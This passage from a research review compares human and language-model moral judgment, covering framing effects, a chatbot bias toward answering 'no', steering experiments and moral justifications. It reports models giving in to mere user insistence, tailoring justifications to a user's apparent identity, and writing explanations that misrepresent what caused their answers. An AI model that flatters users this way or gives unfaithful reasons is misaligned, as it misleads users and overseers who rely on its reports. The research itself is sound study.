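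The third possibility is that preference training made the model cautious about certain topics. Graders may prefer answers that disapprove of incest, whatever the details, because approval could embarrass the developer. GPT-5's willingness to help is evidence against a general caution, which should have made it reluctant to help as well as to approve. The models' leniency is also evidence against it, if the comparison with humans is sound. But training could have made a model cautious about what it endorses and still willing to help with requests, so neither finding rules out this possibility.

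Models are also good at supplying reasons, which makes dumbfounding hard to observe. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated justifications that didn't match their choices. Even if a model can always give reasons, it may not have used any of them to reach its verdict.

### Why a model might give in

A model may also drop its condemnation once the user has rebutted its reasons. If it condemned the family only because it thought the dog meat was unsafe, and the user points out that the family cooked the meat thoroughly, the model should change its verdict. But models also tend to agree with users, and a model that changed its verdict for that reason would also change it in response to a bad argument. Royzman's interviews showed that people feel similar pressure, but his students gave up their reasons and kept their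 verdicts.

An informal test posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Do language models have consistent moral views?*, challenged answers from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with counterarguments. Most answers stayed the same. In one case, all three models had approved of deceiving a wounded archer. After an argument about his dignity, Llama changed its answer every time, while the other two never did. Llama may have changed its answer because of the argument's content or just because it was challenged.

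Researchers could distinguish these by sometimes replacing the argument with insistence alone. Suppose a model condemns the dog meal in 100 conversations. If it changes its verdict 60 times after a sound rebuttal and 50 times after the user only says "You're wrong", the content of the rebuttal accounts for about 10 of the 60 changes. Researchers should also test whether the model starts to condemn an innocent act when users argue badly that it is wrong. The user should not reveal a general moral outlook, because models may adapt to that too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Simmons in which models fitted their justifications to the user's apparent identity.

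### A test with unfamiliar taboos

Researchers could separate intuition, repetition and caution by inventing taboo acts that hardly anyone has discussed. For example, a woman spreads her grandfather's ashes on an icy path to stop herself slipping. He had told her he didn't mind what she did with them, and nobody ever finds out. Each act would have an innocent counterpart on the same topic, such as keeping the ashes in an urn. People would rate all the acts first, since some may not bother anyone.

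The researchers would then test one model before and after preference training. Since the earlier version may not answer questions, they would compare the probabilities it assigns to "wrong" and "fine" as the next word after the story. A model that only repeats common condemnations should condemn incest and cannibalism but respond erratically to the ashes. If the model condemns these acts out of caution, it should do so much less before preference training, and the trained version may also disapprove of the urn. If both versions condemn the new acts roughly in proportion to how much they bother people, and accept the innocent ones, the model has learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics.

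The results might be hard to interpret, because preference training could itself teach a model a general sensitivity to disrespect, as a parent's disapproval might teach a child. The condemnation would then be both a product of training and similar to an intuition. Researchers would also have to ask the model whether anyone was harmed. If it predicts that the woman will regret what she did, it has a reason for condemning her, just as most of Royzman's students had a reason for condemning Julie and Mark.

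## Which details of a case move people, and which move models

People often can't say which details of a case affect their moral verdicts, as with the doctor who may divide a drug among five patients but may not kill one for his organs. Researchers can look for such details without asking for reasons. They write two versions of a case that differ in one respect, collect verdicts on both and calculate

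shift = approval in the changed case − approval in the original case

They can then do the same with a model. Suppose 40% of people approve of an act in the original case and 55% in the changed one, a shift of 15 percentage points. A model that approves 20% of the time in the original case and 35% in the changed one is stricter than people but shifts by the same amount. Another model that approves 40% of the time in both cases matches people on the original but doesn't respond to the change. Comparing approval rates on the original case alone would favour the second model, even though only the first reproduces the shift.

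Some details of a case bear on right and wrong, such as whether anyone could have avoided the harm, while others don't, such as whether the answer in favour of acting is "yes" or "no".

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. In the footbridge dilemma, the man's body stops the trolley, while in the switch dilemma the death on the side track does nothing to save the five. But only the footbridge case involves pushing someone, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

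In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) varied three details of a case separately. They used GPT-4 to turn a diagram of causes and effects into 50 stories with eight versions each. The harm was either a means or a side effect, it was either avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the main character either caused it or failed to prevent it. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. When the harm is unavoidable, a city construction order would close the park anyway.

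One hundred people rated ten of the stories, all with mild harms. They considered the act less permissible when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had more than twice the effect, an estimated 0.24 points compared with 0.09. GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgments shifted in the same directions as people's. Whether the character caused the harm by acting or failed to prevent it made no clear difference to people's or models' judgments.

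The stories contained phrases such as "as a means to", so a model could have responded to the wording without working out what caused what. This is plausible because GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote the stories, and the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately. But people can also respond to a distinction they can't explain, so GPT-4's failure doesn't settle whether models responded only to the wording.

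Newer evidence comes mostly from the footbridge and switch dilemmas. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that two models from the GPT-3.5 family, like people, accepted sacrifices more readily in impersonal cases than in personal ones. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), the study that Himmelreich repeated, covers two later OpenAI models, each of which answered both dilemmas 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of answers and pushing the man in none, a difference of 41.5 points. The reasoning model o1-mini recommended pulling the lever in 99.2% and pushing the man in 40.1%, a difference of 59.1 points. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, people who had to wait before answering approved of the switch more often than the push, by 44 points.

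The models often refused to answer or avoided the question. If we count only clear answers, the difference rises to 57 points for GPT-4o and falls to 33 for o1-mini, so which model looks more sensitive depends on how we treat refusals. Both models' training text probably included these dilemmas.

### Acting, refraining and answering "no"

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models share it. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the dilemmas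 set the greater good against a moral rule, as in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems and favoured inaction more strongly in the moral dilemmas. Dolan reports that they had this stronger preference for inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so greater respect for rules can't explain the whole difference. Engel and colleagues found that models intervened more often than people, but most of their dilemmas were trolley problems, while the dilemmas here were realistic decisions. The stories by Fränken and colleagues differ from both, since they involve mild harms and someone else has already made the choice.

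Cheung and colleagues also found a bias that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could reverse when the wording did. To separate this from omission bias, let *a* be the percentage of answers in favour of acting when "yes" means acting, and *b* the percentage in favour of acting when "no" means acting. Then

overall support for acting = (*a* + *b*) / 2

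bias toward "no" = *b* − *a*

Someone whose view doesn't depend on the wording has equal values of *a* and *b*. A model with *a* = 30 and *b* = 50 supports acting 40% of the time on average and has a 20-point bias toward "no".

A second study with 474 people found both biases in models again, and a third with 491 people found them when it used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers asked whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. 404 Media reports that the wording changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

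Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, and nor did Centaur, the version trained on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that the biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to instil what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

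The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that a chatbot's "no" can come from a habit learned in later training rather than from the case itself. A model without that habit can still respond differently from people in other ways. Centaur, for example, did no better than ordinary chatbots on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios.

### Family, suffering and consequences

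Someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond to changes like this. They began with 302 short dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote up to three variants of each dilemma. One stated the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family". The available actions stayed the same in every variant.

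Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. Nearly all the models favored breaking the rule more often in the variants, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed the rule in the original cases shifted about as much as the others, so a model can be strict on average and still respond to circumstances. The researchers had turned off reasoning in models that had it, and turning it on made little difference.

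For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people saw each version if the researchers divided them evenly. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the text described suffering and 8.3 when it stated the benefits. On average, the models shifted most in response to benefits and least in response to relationships, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and relationships. The differences between people's three figures are small for a survey of this size, so their order could change in a larger one.

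Even when a model and people shift by the same amount on average, they may do so in different cases. Sauter and Schirmer therefore correlated the shifts across the 20 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that responded strongly to relationships, but its shifts had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's. OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral, agreed with people on just 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts had correlations of 0.52 with theirs for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. With 20 cases, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.45, and most of the reported figures were lower than that. The figures still support the paper's modest conclusion that agreement on the original cases does not guarantee agreement on how much a detail matters.

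Every variant added a reason to break the rule, and the models became more willing to break it. Sauter and Schirmer did not include variants with irrelevant additions, so any extra text that made the description more dramatic could have caused some of the shift.

### The feelings of the person who acts

A story can also mention the feelings of the person who acts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 add such feelings to first-person situations from Reddit. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

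Across 4,678 situations on which people tend to disagree, positive feelings generally raised the models' ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen3-8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive feeling and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. Ratings from the larger GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and Gemini's fell slightly when the feeling was positive.

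The researchers also used claims about what someone deserves. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Adding a feeling to such claims reversed the models' ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters did not show these systematic shifts.

An agent's feelings are sometimes morally relevant. Someone who feels remorse, for example, at least recognises that they may have done wrong. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative feeling, while relief lowered them. Some models may therefore respond to what a feeling implies about the person, not just to whether the word is pleasant.

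The human result is compatible with emotions influencing people's moral judgments, because reading about a stranger's joy doesn't necessarily make the reader joyful. Saim and Jiang cite a 2006 experiment in which people in a good mood became less strict about moral rules. Their own study tested how people and models respond to an emotion in the story, as did the descriptions of suffering. People responded to the victims' suffering but not systematically to the agent's feelings, while many of the models responded to both.

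### A bad smell earlier in the day

Some psychologists have reported that irrelevant surroundings affect how people behave and judge. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues looked for similar effects in models by collecting 30 short texts and 30 images with no bearing on the moral question. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell.

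Researchers placed pleasant, neutral or unpleasant texts before moral choices and tested four models, three of them small. In cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 percentage points less likely to follow the moral rule. Pleasant and neutral texts also made that model less likely to follow the rule, so much of the drop was not due to the unpleasantness. Comparison with a neutral text gives a better estimate of how much the emotional content mattered, and by that measure the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points.

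Unpleasant texts also made the small models more critical of other people. With an unpleasant text, Qwen3-4B was over 20 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong than with no added text, and over 15 points more likely than with a neutral text. The judgments of others by GPT-4.1, the only large model, did not change significantly on most measures. Images had similar but weaker effects.

Shaw and colleagues compared the models with earlier findings about people instead of giving people the same texts. The direction of the effect is similar in models and people, but the size may not be. The Llama result also shows a weakness in experiments that compare an altered case only with the original. Any added text can change a model's answer, so researchers need a neutral addition as a control.

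### When more is at stake

In an emergency, people may stop following a rule they normally accept. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) explain this in terms of mental effort. On their account, following a rule takes little effort and usually works well enough. Weighing consequences, or working out what everyone affected would agree to, takes more effort and becomes worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

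Two hundred people each judged one of two stories, with either low or high stakes. In the first, a doctor faces ten patients in a queue, and the patient at the front is never the sickest. The symptoms are worse in the high-stakes version, but the difference in severity between the front patient and the sickest stays the same. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to treat the patient at the front first, and how acceptable to treat someone else first.

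| Who answered | Treat the first patient first (low → high stakes) | Treat someone else first (low → high stakes) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 |

People preferred to keep to the queue when the stakes were lower and to treat someone else when they were higher. GPT-4 shifted in the same direction but still preferred to keep to the queue, and when asked whom the doctor should ideally treat, it always chose the first patient. Mixtral preferred to treat someone else whatever the stakes. GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the story or declined to give a rating, so its few answers are weak evidence.

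In the other story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue. People's rating of accepting the offer rose from 4.4 to 5.3 with the larger sum. GPT-4's rose from 3.3 to 3.8, and Mixtral's from 3.5 to 5.1. Mixtral's ratings therefore didn't respond to the stakes in the hospital story, but responded more than people's did in the door story. With only two stories and three old models, we can't draw a general conclusion about how stakes affect models' ratings.

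The human result makes it harder to treat a response to details as a sign of intuition. If Wu and colleagues are right, people's verdicts changed because higher stakes led them to deliberate more. But people could also have reacted immediately to the severe symptoms or the huge sum. The researchers did not limit response times, but they suggest doing so as a further test.

### Noticing what matters

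All these experiments put the important detail in a short text, where it is hard to miss. In ordinary life, people first have to notice it. Someone who finds an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which details matter when nobody has picked them out in advance.

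Researchers gave six models and a group of lay people 12 published moral vignettes and asked them to list the morally relevant features, explain how important each was and why, reach a conclusion and name any further information they needed. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without being told to look for a particular verdict. In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new vignettes, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers.

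The results give each model a score, *β*, relative to the lay people. The estimated chance that a judge prefers the model's answer is

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*))

On the published vignettes, four of the six models identified relevant features better than lay people did, and none did worse. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58% of the time. On the new vignettes, no model did better than lay people and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowers its chance of being preferred from 53% to 41%. The other two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek, had chances of 45% and 47%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ reliably from lay people.

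Kilov and colleagues gave the humans an advantage by choosing the best of several human answers to each vignette but using each model's first answer. A typical person might have done worse than Claude. This selection can't easily explain the models' decline between experiments, because the researchers also picked the best human answers in the first one. But the vignettes changed in several ways at once. The models may have struggled with the irrelevant details, done worse without the moral vocabulary, or done better in the first experiment because they had seen the published cases in training.

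Once the models had identified some features, they did about as well as people at giving reasons for them and drawing a conclusion. Philosophers did no better than lay people on any measure. But the judges compared written lists, and a person can react to a detail without listing it. The experiment is therefore a more direct test of whether people and models can report which details matter than of whether those details affect their first judgment.

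### Sorting the details

The table groups the details by whose verdicts they affect more. The evidence for some rows comes from a single study or from models that developers have since replaced.

| Affects | Detail | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and models | Harm as a means; avoidable harm; pushing instead of using a switch; stated benefits; a victim's suffering | Most models respond more to stated benefits than people do |
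| People more | A victim who is close to them; higher stakes | Some models respond strongly to one or the other |
| Models more | A preference for inaction | People sometimes share it, but less strongly |
| Models only, or almost only | "Yes" or "no" wording; the agent's feelings | Larger models respond less to the agent's feelings |
| Uncertain | Unrelated surroundings; option labels | Researchers did not test people on the same materials |

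Moral philosophers also consider the details in the first row important. Models responded to several of them in newly written cases, so they did more than recall the answers to famous dilemmas. They may still have been predicting people's verdicts.

The second row shows a difference of degree between people and models. People responded to stated benefits too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded strongly to suffering and relationships, so the row doesn't support the idea that people rely on feeling and models on calculation. The evidence for the difference comes from 20 dilemmas for relationships and two stories for stakes.

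A model whose answers shift in ways that people's do not, such as toward "no", can still be sensitive to the moral details of a case. When Sauter and Schirmer averaged over question formats and option orders, the models still responded to those details. Such an average is less informative for a model whose answers depend heavily on the labels, like the small one that Oh and Demberg tested.

Researchers need to know whether people show these shifts before they deliberate in order to connect them with intuition. People apparently do in the footbridge and switch dilemmas. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, approval differed between the two dilemmas by 41 points among hurried people, nearly the same difference as among those who had to wait, although the time limit was generous. The studies comparing models with people on avoidable harm, family ties and suffering did not separate hurried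 from unhurried judgments, so those human shifts could come from intuition, deliberation or both.

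## Inside the model, and the link between its reasons and its verdicts

Researchers can't tell how a model computes its verdicts just from the verdicts and the details that change them, so they also study the computations it performs before answering. If a model's parameters are published, researchers can record every number it computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

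### Reading a model's activity and changing it

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. A probe is a simple formula that uses an activation to predict a property of the text, such as whether a story involves cruelty. Sauter and Schirmer link this kind of research to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of possible activations.

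One way to find such a direction is to average the activations for stories that involve cruelty and subtract the average for stories that don't. Let **v** be the result, scaled to a length of 1, and let **h** be the activation for a new story. The story's score is

*s* = **v** · **h**

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. A high score means that the activation resembles those for the cruel stories.

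An accurate probe shows that the activation contains information about cruelty, but the model may not use that information to reach its verdict. To test whether it does, researchers need an intervention, which changes the activation while the model is running. The most common kind, called steering, adds a multiple of the direction:

**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

Because **v** has length 1, this raises the score by exactly *α*. The remaining layers then run as usual, and researchers check whether the answer changes.

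Suppose a probe correctly detects cruelty in 90% of stories. Researchers then remove the cruelty direction from the model's activations, and four verdicts in 100 change. If removing a random direction changes three, the model evidently contains the information but hardly uses it for its verdicts. Researchers need the random direction as a control because a large enough disturbance will change any model's answers.

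### Moral categories in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses both probes and interventions. It takes its categories from moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop and which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers tested seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions.

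The researchers computed the directions from 1,325 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by GPT-5-mini and checked by experts. In one, a girl points and smirks when a stranger drops a phone on a train. About a sixth of the scenarios broke only a social convention, and the researchers compared each foundation with these. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation each post expressed, without showing the models the labels.

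In all seven models trained only on text prediction, posts about each foundation scored higher than the comparison posts, but the separation was modest. In the median model, a post about authority had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a comparison post, and a post about loyalty had a 56% chance, where 50% would mean no separation. These figures are biased upward because the researchers used the layer with the largest separation for each model and foundation.

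Further training changed these differences but did not create them. It sharpened the care category in the smaller Llama model and weakened all five categories in the smallest Qwen model. Models can tell moral topics apart without preference training, but they might still need it to condemn taboo acts.

The location of the moral foundations in the network varies between models. The researchers looked for them using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of features, each of which tends to respond to a narrow range of texts. In the smaller Llama model, the features that best matched the foundations were around the middle, in layers 15 to 19 of 32. They were near the beginning and the end in the smallest Qwen model, and near the end in a larger one.

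The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, before the model wrote anything. The models therefore distinguished between kinds of moral concern without written reasoning, as an intuition requires. But a model can recognise that a text is about harm without judging that the harm is wrong. One feature labelled "care" responded to a passage about preventing cavities in children's teeth, and one labelled "authority" responded to the job title "assistant professor".

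The paper's abstract reports that models distinguish the foundations in a way that matches human judgments. These judgments are people's labels for the concern a post expresses, not ratings of how wrong an act is. The models grouped the foundations differently from the standard theory, which puts care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Sanctity stood apart from the others in 12 models, and none clearly separated loyalty from authority. The researchers note that the groupings also vary between human cultures, and warn against treating their results as a test of the theory.

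### What steering changed

The same researchers steered all 14 models toward and away from each foundation, changing the activations by up to 20% of their usual size. They measured the effect with a moral questionnaire that uses ratings from 1 to 5. If *p*(*t*) is the probability the model assigns to rating *t*, its score for an item is

1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

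In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The steering did little general damage, as scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. But the researchers again picked the most responsive layer for each combination, and some foundations responded much less than others. In the smaller Llama model with further training, ratings for authority moved less than a fifth as much as those for care.

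The experiment shows that these directions can affect which values a model endorses, but not that they affect its verdict on a case like the footbridge dilemma. Nunes and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that models' abstract principles can differ from their judgments of concrete cases.

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered models along an internal direction representing "moral history", the good or bad acts narrated earlier in a prompt. This changed moral choices as intended, in both directions, in seven of eight models, and in five of the eight on a separate set of moral stories. An internal state with moral content can therefore influence a choice, but this one represented earlier conduct rather than the act the model had to judge.

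It is also hard to tell what a direction represents. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found directions for rule-based and consequence-based judgment in a Qwen model. Steering along them changed the answers about as much as rewording the question to ask about rules instead of consequences. The directions may therefore represent the question's wording rather than two ways of judging an act.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) raises a more serious problem. Its researchers derived steering directions for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They tested these directions against random directions on eight new situations in three models. If the Kantian and utilitarian directions are interchangeable, as the title indicates, a change in verdict after steering toward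 Kant is poor evidence that the model contains a separate Kantian process. Anyone looking inside a model for the two processes of Greene's theory would likewise have to steer toward each process and check that the effects differ.

### The setting of a dilemma

If a model responds to the moral content of a case, changing the setting alone shouldn't change its verdict. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined which neurons (single units within a layer) are active in different settings. They used the Transluce platform, which gives each neuron a description based on the texts that activate it most. They counted a neuron as related to ethics if its description contained a word such as "fairness" or "harm", and removed some false matches by hand.

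The 54 prompts included 31 versions of the trolley problem. In 15 of these, the means of stopping the trolley varied, from a lever to a military order. In the other 16, the people on the tracks varied in religion, nationality, age and other traits. Ethics-related neurons made up about 5% of those listed for each kind of prompt. When the researchers ranked neurons by activity, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others.

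The most prominent groups of neurons often matched the setting of the dilemma. The largest group concerned the military when the means was a military order, and sport when the people on the tracks were sports fans. The leading groups concerned similar topics in the switch and footbridge dilemmas, although most people judge these two cases differently. If the model also treats them differently, the topics of these groups do not explain why.

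Moral vocabulary alone did not make ethics-related neurons rank highly. When the prompt asked the model to order Haidt's five foundations by importance, the highest ethics-related neuron ranked 78th, compared with third in the footbridge dilemma. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people activates these neurons more than moral words do. They report one exception, a question about the role of the United States in the world, for which the highest ethics-related neuron ranked second.

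The researchers describe their study as exploratory and do not claim that a model's activity is structured like human moral cognition. They recorded one response per prompt and made no interventions, so they can't tell whether any of these neurons affected a verdict. Two prompts that were identical except for spacing shared only six of their ten most active neurons, which suggests that small differences in which neurons are most active mean little. The records also combined activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so an ethics-related neuron may have been active because the model was already writing about ethics.

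Ethics may play a larger part in the model's verdicts than the 5% figure suggests. A good judgment about a medical dilemma depends on medical information, so neurons for medicine may contribute to the moral judgment. To find out, Dasdan and colleagues propose rewording a case without changing its moral content. If the verdict changes, researchers could alter the neurons that respond to the wording and see whether the change disappears.

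### Sophisticated reasons for every dilemma

A model's written reasons are much easier to study than its activations, but they may not describe how it reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites two studies of this problem. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what caused their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same in models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

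*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examined moral justifications from 13 models on six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of the stolen drug. The researchers collected over 600 responses using three kinds of prompt. Other models then assigned each justification to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles.

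| Kohlberg stage | Share of model responses | Approximate share for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5–6 | 86% | 20% |

The models' justifications also hardly varied. The average stage was between 5.28 and 5.61 for every dilemma, and asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. The correlation measuring each model's consistency across dilemmas was above 0.90. The researchers conclude that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

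Most models' justifications broadly matched their choices. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models combined high-stage justifications with choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both specially trained in reasoning.

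Scoring by stage has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The models that assigned the stages also had preference training, so they may score highly the same phrases that this training rewards. Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble what preference training aims for, so the training may almost guarantee high scores. The human figures are rough and come partly from the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded people's choices but not their arguments.

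The lack of variation is weaker evidence than it appears. If nearly every answer scores 5 or 6, scores can't vary much between dilemmas. Two justifications at the same stage can also rely on different considerations, such as the value of life and the duty to keep a promise, so a stage score can't establish that the responses are "logically indistinguishable", as the researchers call them.

It is also unclear how a choice can belong to a stage. Kohlberg ranked the arguments people gave, and the same choice can follow from different arguments. A man might steal the drug because a good husband would, or because life matters more than property. Calling the theft a lower-stage choice assumes the first reason. The mismatch would be more convincing if a model wrote that nobody may be sacrificed for others and then chose to push the man off the footbridge.

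### What detached reasons suggest about people and models

When people's reasons seem detached from their judgments, as in moral dumbfounding, psychologists often take this as a sign that an intuition came first. If the stated reasons didn't produce the judgment, something else did, and a quick intuition is a good candidate because the timed experiments give independent evidence that people judge quickly. The inference isn't certain, since a person might be repeating a rule or, as Royzman's interviews suggest, might have dropped a good reason under pressure.

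The same inference is much weaker for a model, because far more explanations remain after researchers rule out the written reasons. A model's verdict could come from a stored answer to a famous dilemma, from a phrase that often appears near the word "wrong", or from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A model with that tendency might explain its "no" by appealing to human dignity. That reason would not be the real cause of the verdict, but a preference for the word "no" is not a moral intuition either.

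The way models learn makes this more likely. If Haidt is right, much written moral argument is post-hoc justification. A model trained on such text learns which verdicts people give and which justifications usually follow them. It can produce both in the right order without the intuition that came first in the people who wrote them. Preference training can further separate a model's reasons from its verdicts by rewarding principled language even where the model's choices stay the same.

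A model could therefore have learned both its verdicts and its reasons from text, with neither producing the other. They would usually agree because they agree in the training text, and sometimes disagree because the model learned them from different examples. The mismatches in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* fit this account at least as well as one based on intuition.

The account can't be completely true of a single response, though, because what a model has already written influences what it writes next. If researchers replaced a model's first word, "wrong", with "permissible", it would probably go on to defend the act. That would be post-hoc justification, but we would learn nothing about intuition from it, because the researchers would have supplied the verdict.

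### How to tell the explanations apart

Interventions could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model writes its reasons before its verdict, and a probe can predict the verdict before the model has written anything. Researchers could edit the written reasons so that they support the opposite conclusion. In a separate experiment, they could leave the text alone and steer the early activity that predicts the verdict. The table gives the results to expect if only one explanation is true.

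| Explanation | After editing the written reasons | After steering the early activity |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasons produce the verdict | The verdict changes | The verdict changes only if the reasons do |
| An early verdict produces the reasons | The verdict stays the same | Both change |
| The model produces the verdict and reasons separately | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes but the reasons do not |

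Real models may well show a mixture, which may differ between familiar and new dilemmas. A model whose verdict forms early and then produces its reasons would come closest to Haidt's account of people. But that early verdict could still be a memory of the usual answer, so the test would need unfamiliar cases.

A further experiment could test whether something in a model persists after its verdict changes, as Huemer says an appearance can outlast a contrary conclusion. Researchers could find a direction that predicts the model's usual verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas and use steering to confirm that it affects them. They could then tell the model that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other, as Engel and colleagues did, and measure its score along that direction again. If the answer changed to "wrong" while the score still indicated "permissible", something in the model would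 have persisted despite the new verdict.

Even then, the score might represent what the model predicts most people would say, which the instruction gives it no reason to revise. Researchers could check this by including acts that the model accepts but expects most people to condemn. If the score followed the predicted opinion in those cases, the surviving state would be knowledge about human intuitions rather than an intuition of the model's own.

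## Does a moral intuition need feeling or a body?

Suppose researchers found a state in a model that came before its reasons, produced its verdict and outlasted contrary instructions. A critic could still deny that this state was a moral intuition, because the model felt nothing. The argument from feeling runs:

1. A moral intuition is at least partly a feeling.
2. Language models feel nothing.
3. Therefore, language models have no moral intuitions.

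The conclusion follows only if "feeling" means the same thing in both premises.

The first premise comes from moral sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment depends on emotion. David Hume defended a version of it in the eighteenth century, and Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz have done so more recently. Raffaele Rodogno has applied it to robots. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes Rodogno's comparison between the concept of moral wrongness and the concept of red. A blind person with a device that detects colours could draw most of the inferences about red that sighted people draw, but would miss those that depend on what red looks like. In Rodogno's view, someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

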